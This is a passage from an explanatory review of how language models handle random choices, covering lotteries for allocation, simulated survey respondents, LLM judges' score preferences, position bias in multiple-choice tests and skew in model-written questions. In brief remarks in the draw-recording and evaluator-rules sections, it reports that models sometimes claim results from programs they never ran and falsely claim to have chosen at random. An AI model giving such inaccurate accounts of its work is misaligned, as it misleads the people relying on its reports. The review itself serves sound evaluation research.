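Another version used disagreement between models to decide who entered the lottery. The researchers trained 11 models on different samples of the data and gave a place to everyone whom all 11 ranked in the top quarter. A lottery filled the remaining places from the others whom at least one model ranked in the top quarter, and each person's chance was proportional to the number of models that ranked them there. For one type of model, the lottery filled about a third of the places and lowered the success rate from 64.3% to 64.1%.

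The lottery did little harm partly because the models predicted unemployment poorly. Someone just above the cut-off was hardly more likely to need help than someone just below it, so swapping them made little difference. With an accurate model, a lottery would do more harm and the argument from uncertainty would be weaker. Jain and colleagues answer that people with claims still deserve a chance when the predictions are good, which will persuade only readers who accept Broome's theory or a similar one.

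Randomizing also does not correct a shared error in the weights. Suppose a model's mistake gives someone a 5% chance with each employer instead of the 25% their qualifications warrant. Ten independent lotteries would all reject that person 60% of the time, which is better than certain rejection but far from the 6% at the correct weight.

Jain and colleagues do not extend the argument to criminal trials, because a defendant's guilt does not depend on how the other defendants compare. They also reject the suggestion that human inconsistency already supplies enough randomness, because people's errors often fall on the same marginalized groups.

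### Recording the draw

The safest course for the clinic is not to let the model make the random choice. The staff can settle the list of patients and the rule that turns a number into a name, show both to everyone concerned, and only then get a random number from a source they do not control. Staff who can change the list after seeing the number, or ask for another number, can choose the winner. Officials published the serial numbers several days before the 1917 draft lottery so that nobody could suspect them of assigning favourable ones afterwards.

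A record of a draw can be simple. In a paper on state lotteries, Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues list their names in a random order generated by an American Economic Association tool, and they print the tool's confirmation code in a footnote. A model could run the clinic's draw in the same way, since models with a random number tool follow stated odds about as accurately as exact draws would. But the record has to be the tool's log, because models sometimes report results from programs they never ran.

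An external draw picks the winner, but someone still has to decide who enters and with what weight. If a model decides this, its preferences can still bias the outcome. Marcuzzi and colleagues found much weaker preferences between women and men when models judged one person at a time than when they compared two, though they warn that separate judgments can still be biased. Separate yes-or-no judgments of eligibility would therefore probably be safer than a ranking.

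Setting the weights raises a moral question that drawing random numbers cannot settle. Piller asks whether a young patient has a stronger claim to scarce treatment than an old one. The young patient's claim is stronger if people have a claim to a reasonably long life, but if sick people simply have a claim to medical care, the two claims are equal and the patients should have equal chances.

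## Evaluation, machine judges and simulated survey respondents

Simulated surveys and many tests of language models need hundreds of fair draws. Researchers often treat each call to a model as an independent draw from a distribution they care about, such as the opinions of a population. If the model gives the same answer every time, the usual statistics still produce a result that looks very precise.

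Suppose 60% of a country's adults support a policy, and a researcher asks a model 1,000 times to answer as one of them. If the model answers "support" every time, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of supporters runs from 99.6% to 100%. That interval is a good estimate of how the model answers this prompt, but it is about 40 percentage points above the actual share of adults who support the policy.

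More calls would not help. Zhao and colleagues split the expected error after N separate calls into two parts, roughly

error(N) ≈ Δ + c/√N

Here Δ is the distance between the model's own distribution and the target, and c/√N is sampling noise. Only the noise shrinks as N grows. A model that always gives the same answer has no sampling noise, so in this example the error is 0.40 whether the model is called once or a thousand times.

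### Simulated survey respondents

Surveys are slow and expensive, so some researchers ask language models to answer in place of people, a practice they call silicon sampling. In the standard method, from a 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues, each prompt describes an imaginary respondent, or persona, and asks for that person's answer. The researcher then adds up the answers from many personas.

Jang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4o with 100 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys, all with five-point answer scales. They created 100 personas, each with a combination of race, sex, age, education, income and party taken from Pew's respondents. GPT-4o answered every question once as each persona. The total variation distance between its answers and Pew's results averaged 0.46, whereas 100 perfectly random draws from Pew's results would average at most about 0.08.

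They also repeated the call 50 times for each of 100 persona-question pairs. For 57 pairs, all 50 answers were the same, and for 80 pairs, one answer came up more than 90% of the time. The average entropy was about 0.2 bits out of a possible 2.3.

Millions of people can share the same six attributes and still disagree, and a persona that always gives one answer removes all of that disagreement. Fixed answers would be harmless if each persona stood for one real person.

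Jang and colleagues did no better when they copied the personas' attributes from people who had actually answered each question. The distance was 0.48, not significantly different from 0.46. They got a much lower average distance, 0.22, with a single call per question that mentioned no personas and asked what share of the population would choose each option.

Unlike in the tests with stated probabilities, GPT-4o could not copy this distribution from the prompt, so the result is stronger evidence that the model contains information that its single answers don't reveal. But it may partly be recalling Pew's published results, and it might do worse on a population that nobody has surveyed. Even on the 25 questions where description was least accurate, it was more accurate than the personas, with a distance of 0.34 against 0.49.

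Other studies have found the same lack of variety. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated answers varied less than people's on all 27 questions and kept only about 24% of the variance. On eight questions, seven of them about ethical norms, every simulated respondent gave the same answer. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) reports that when a question allows several answers, there are some options that no simulated respondent picks.

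A simulated survey can also get each question's percentages right but misrepresent which opinions go together. Suppose half of a population supports policy A, and the same half supports policy B. A simulation that treats the two opinions as unrelated would get both percentages right, but only 25% of its respondents would support both policies, instead of 50%. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) points out that most evaluations of simulated surveys score one question at a time, which cannot detect this error. Asking a model to describe each question's results separately has the same weakness, because the descriptions don't show how the opinions are related.

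### Varying the prompt

Some simulations need an answer from each respondent, for example because the respondents later talk to each other. For these, Jang and colleagues keep the persona and vary the rest of the prompt. For each call, they randomly pick one of the 36 combinations of four answer orders, three question wordings and three ways of presenting the persona. With the same number of calls, the average distance fell from 0.46 to 0.36.

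Most of the benefit came from varying the order and the wording. On a subset of 13 questions, varying only the order gave 60% of the improvement, varying only the wording gave 56%, and varying both gave 99%. Changing only the spaces, punctuation and opening phrase gave 13%, and raising the temperature to 1.5 gave about 15%.

A smaller distance does not prove that the answers are more realistic, because noise can also reduce it. Suppose people's answers to a question split 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%. A model that always gives the most common answer has a distance of 0.60. A model that picks evenly among the five options has a distance of 0.30, although its answers contain no information about anyone's opinions.

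Jang and colleagues therefore ran three tests to see whether the added variety was more than noise. Noise should blur the differences between Democratic and Republican personas, but the number of questions with a significant party difference rose from 27 to 33 out of 50. The party gaps also matched Pew's slightly better, with a correlation of 0.68 instead of 0.57. Finally, they compared the pooled answers of two small open models with each model's own description of public opinion. For Qwen3-8B, the distance between the pooled answers and the description fell from 0.51 to 0.29, which was smaller than the pooled answers' distance of 0.36 from an even split.

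The first result is hard to explain as noise. The second rests on 25 questions, too few to tell a correlation of 0.57 from one of 0.68. The third is only moderately convincing, because noise would also move a single repeated answer closer to any spread-out description. A more direct test would replace some of the original answers with evenly random ones until the two sets of answers were equally spread out, then compare each set with Pew's results.

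The method cannot produce an answer that the model never gives under any wording, and on questions with only two options it made Qwen2.5-7B worse, raising the distance from 0.15 to 0.22. Jang and colleagues do not know why reordering the options changes an otherwise fixed answer. If a persona agrees under one order and disagrees under another, the answer depended on the order rather than on anything about the respondent. The overall spread of answers can therefore look realistic while many individual answers mean very little.

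### Scores that judges favour

Developers often use a language model to score other models' replies or summaries, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. If the judge favours certain numbers, this can affect the scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a preference for the score 4, and *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites studies in which judges avoided both ends of the scale. Repeating the call doesn't reveal this bias, because five scores of 4 from the same model may all reflect the same preference rather than independent agreement.

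Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure the habit by asking the judge for random numbers. They use ten wordings of a request for a random integer within the scoring range, read off the probability of each score y, and average the results to get P_random(y). With U(y) for the uniform probability, which is 1/5 on a five-point scale, the correction for each score is

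B(y) = log U(y) − log P_random(y)

This is negative for scores the judge picks too often and positive for scores it picks too rarely. When the judge evaluates a real text, they add the correction to the logit l(y) of each score:

P̃(y) = softmax(l(y) + λB(y))

The final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by P̃(y). λ controls the strength of the correction, and Asato and colleagues choose it using examples that people have scored.

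Suppose a judge asked for a random score from 1 to 5 picks 4 with 60% probability and each other score with 10%. It then rates a summary, giving 40% probability to a 3 and 60% to a 4, for an average of 3.6. With λ = 1, the correction in effect divides each probability by its random-choice counterpart, which gives 0.4/0.1 = 4 for a score of 3 and 0.6/0.6 = 1 for a score of 4. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives probabilities of 80% and 20%, so the average score falls from 3.6 to 3.2.

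Asato and colleagues tested the correction on five open judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In a second version, they put the scoring instructions before the request for a random number. The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores. Contextual calibration, an older method, measures a model's preferences by giving it an empty input such as "N/A".

| Task | No correction | Random-number correction | With task instructions | Contextual calibration |
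|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.156 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.350 | 0.380 | 0.368 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 | 0.650 | 0.715 | 0.681 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 | 0.581 | 0.617 | 0.628 |

The largest gain, on sentence similarity, came mostly from Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47, while the other four judges gained 0.02 on average. Contextual calibration did better on two of the four tasks, so asking for random numbers is not clearly the best way to measure a judge's preferences.

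The helpfulness task shows how the method can fail. Human raters mostly gave the maximum score of 4, but most judges gave 3 far too often. The judges rarely chose 3 as a random number, so the correction made 3 even more likely. The method assumes that a judge is biased towards the same numbers when scoring as when picking at random, which was not true here.

The preferences also varied between judges. Llama and Prometheus, a model trained for evaluation, favoured the highest scores, and Gemma favoured both ends of the scale. Qwen and Mistral tended to choose 1, though not when the scale ran from 1 to 5. Adding the task instructions changed the preferences considerably, so an evaluator would have to measure them separately for each judge, task and scale.

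### Order and labels in multiple-choice tests

A model that can identify the correct answer to a multiple-choice question should choose it wherever it appears. If it can't, it still has to pick an option, and its biases affect which one it picks, much as they do when it picks a random number.

The best-known early study is a 2024 paper by Chujie Zheng's group. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) reports that the group found that models prefer certain option letters and that the letters themselves are a main cause, alongside the positions of the options. The group's correction, PriDe, estimates the preference for each letter by reordering the options of a few questions, then divides that preference out of the answers to the rest. Asato and colleagues' correction works similarly.

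The favoured position depends on the model. In *SCOPE* (2025), the ChatGPT and Llama models mostly chose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the same position up to 91.67% of the time.

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects. They ran the test four times, with every correct answer at A in the first run, B in the second, C in the third and D in the fourth. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst results. The last column uses a smaller set of questions in Chinese.

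| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Position bias was worst in the smallest model but did not fall steadily with size above that, although Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less of it. In direct answers, Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-32B. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias more consistently, at least in English. Models with a separate reasoning mode, which write much longer reasoning, had almost no position bias.

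*GYROval*, by contrast, reports that step-by-step reasoning does not eliminate the bias. The two findings may differ because they concern different kinds of question. A model can reason its way to the correct answer to an exam question, and the answer's position then no longer matters. *GYROval* tests cultural values, where there may be no correct answer. Foster's game experiments fit this explanation, because models that reasoned still chose the first-listed action almost every time when the payoffs gave them no reason to prefer either action.

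Position bias does not always distort an average score much. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided option D. But the test's correct answers were spread about evenly over the four letters, and one ordinary run gave nearly the same score as the average over all four positions.

Models that choose a letter equally often on average can also behave very differently. Suppose an evaluator asks each four-option question four times, rotating the options so that each one appears once under every letter. One model always answers A on 20% of the questions and picks the same option every time on the rest, whatever its letter. Another model changes its option on 80% of the questions, and about 44% of its answers to those questions are A, with the rest split evenly among B, C and D. Both models answer A about 40% of the time overall.

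Ok and colleagues separate the two cases with an exact formula:

spread of the letter shares = flip rate × positional skew

The spread is the standard deviation of the four letters' shares of all answers. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order, and the positional skew is the same standard deviation for those questions alone. In the example, the flip rate times the positional skew is 0.20 × 0.433 for the first model and 0.80 × 0.108 for the second, so both have a spread of about 0.087. The product equals the spread because a model that sticks to one option on a question answers once with each letter, so only questions on which its choice changes can make the shares uneven.

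In tests of 41 open models on 12 benchmarks, less accurate models had much higher flip rates (a rank correlation of −0.95). Flips were most common when a model's top two options had similar probabilities. The researchers then compared PriDe with a method that presents each question twice, with the options in original and reverse order, and multiplies each option's two probabilities.

| Remedy | Accuracy gap between letters (points) | Pairs of models that change rank with the order | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in questions always answered wrongly the same way (points) |
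|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Both orders | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then both orders | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe mainly reduces the skew, so answers still change with the order of the options but favour one letter less. Asking in both orders mainly reduces the flip rate, which makes rankings of models more stable. Part of that stability comes from models repeatedly giving the same wrong answer, so Ok and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy alongside the skew and the flip rate.

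### Tests and prompts written by models

Models that write multiple-choice questions can also be biased in where they place the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues asked six models for 1,000 medical questions each, in separate calls, with an instruction to distribute the correct answers evenly among A, B, C and D. None of the models came close to an even split. GPT-4o put 46.8% of the correct answers at B and 5.5% at D, so a student who knew no medicine could score about 47% on its questions by always choosing B. gpt-oss-120B put 54.6% at C and 4.5% at A.

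The instruction is hard to follow in separate calls, because a single question cannot have an even distribution. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, instead asked for sets of questions, such as 16 about one news article. Without special instructions, nearly all the models they tested underused option D. When they asked for balance across the set, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro came close to an even split on two of the three tasks, though smaller models still struggled. As with lists of numbers, an even split does not make the order unpredictable.

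When models write multiple-choice questions, they seem to decide partly in advance where to put the correct answer. Tang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the network's internal values at the end of a question, before the model had written any options. The classifier predicted the position of the correct answer better than chance. Changing these values in Llama-3.2-3B moved the correct answer from A to B in about 22% of cases.

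In a second test by Zhao and colleagues, six models each wrote 1,000 prompts for an image generator, again in separate calls. Each prompt described a person in a coat. Across the prompts, sex and ethnicity had to match US census figures, height had to follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the seven coat colours had to be equally likely.

All six models missed all four targets. GPT-4o made 75% of its people men and 33.5% Asian, compared with targets of 49.5% and 6.5%. It described no Hispanic people, although the target was 20%. Llama 4 made 97% of its people women, and Llama 3.3 gave 96% of its people green coats. The standard deviation of height was between 0.9 and 5.6 cm, so very tall and very short people were mostly missing.

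The instructions may have contributed, because they included a sample answer about a Hispanic woman in a blue coat. Llama 4's people were mostly women and 43% Hispanic, as if it had partly copied the sample, while GPT-4o seems to have avoided it. But even when Zhao and colleagues tested five models on one attribute at a time, only one of the 20 results matched its target, so handling four attributes at once was not the main difficulty. The match was DeepSeek's result for sex, where the other four models described women about 97% of the time or more.

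An image generator given these prompts would produce a dataset with the same imbalances, and any model trained on that dataset would reproduce them.

### Rules for evaluators

Ordinary software should make every random choice in an evaluation. It can shuffle the options before a model answers a multiple-choice question. When a model writes the question, the software can shuffle the options afterwards and update the answer key to match. For generated prompts, it can draw the sex, ethnicity, height and coat colour at random and have the model write only the description. *GYROval* reports that telling a model the order is random does not remove its position bias, and concludes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy when a service returns only text. Evaluators should not rely on a model's claim that it chose at random, since such claims are often false when the choice is between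 social groups.

Evaluators should also repeat at least some calls and report the full distribution of answers, along with the temperature and the number of calls. Jang and colleagues note that an evaluation with only one call per question cannot detect a collapsed distribution. Reports on simulated surveys should include the spread of answers within each persona and a comparison with real respondents.

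The spread within one prompt needs a separate measurement from the spread across prompts. If pᵥ is the share of "yes" answers to version v of a prompt, and p̄ is the average share over all versions, the total variance splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵥ(1 − pᵥ) + variance of pᵥ

The first part comes from different answers to the same prompt, and the second from differences between prompts. Foster's data show how much the balance between them can vary. The figures below are for immediate answers in symmetric matching pennies, with 40 replies to each of two prompts that list the two actions in opposite orders.

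| Model | Chose Top when listed first | Chose Top when listed second | Pooled share | Variance due to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 | 77.5% | 0% | 39% | 63% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 52.5% | 40% | 46% | 2% |

Gemma's pooled share is exactly the 50% expected from a fair coin, but anyone who knows the order of the list can predict its answer. Only Nemotron's answers were unpredictable within each prompt, although its pooled share is slightly less even.

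The same distinction determines how wide an error bar should be. Suppose an evaluator makes 50 calls with each of 36 prompt versions, and half of the versions always produce "yes" while the other half always produce "no". Treating the 1,800 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. But an evaluator who wants to generalize to other wordings has only 36 different observations, and the standard error is about 8 points. A small pilot with repeated calls can show this in advance, so the evaluator can spend the remaining budget on new wordings instead of more repeats.
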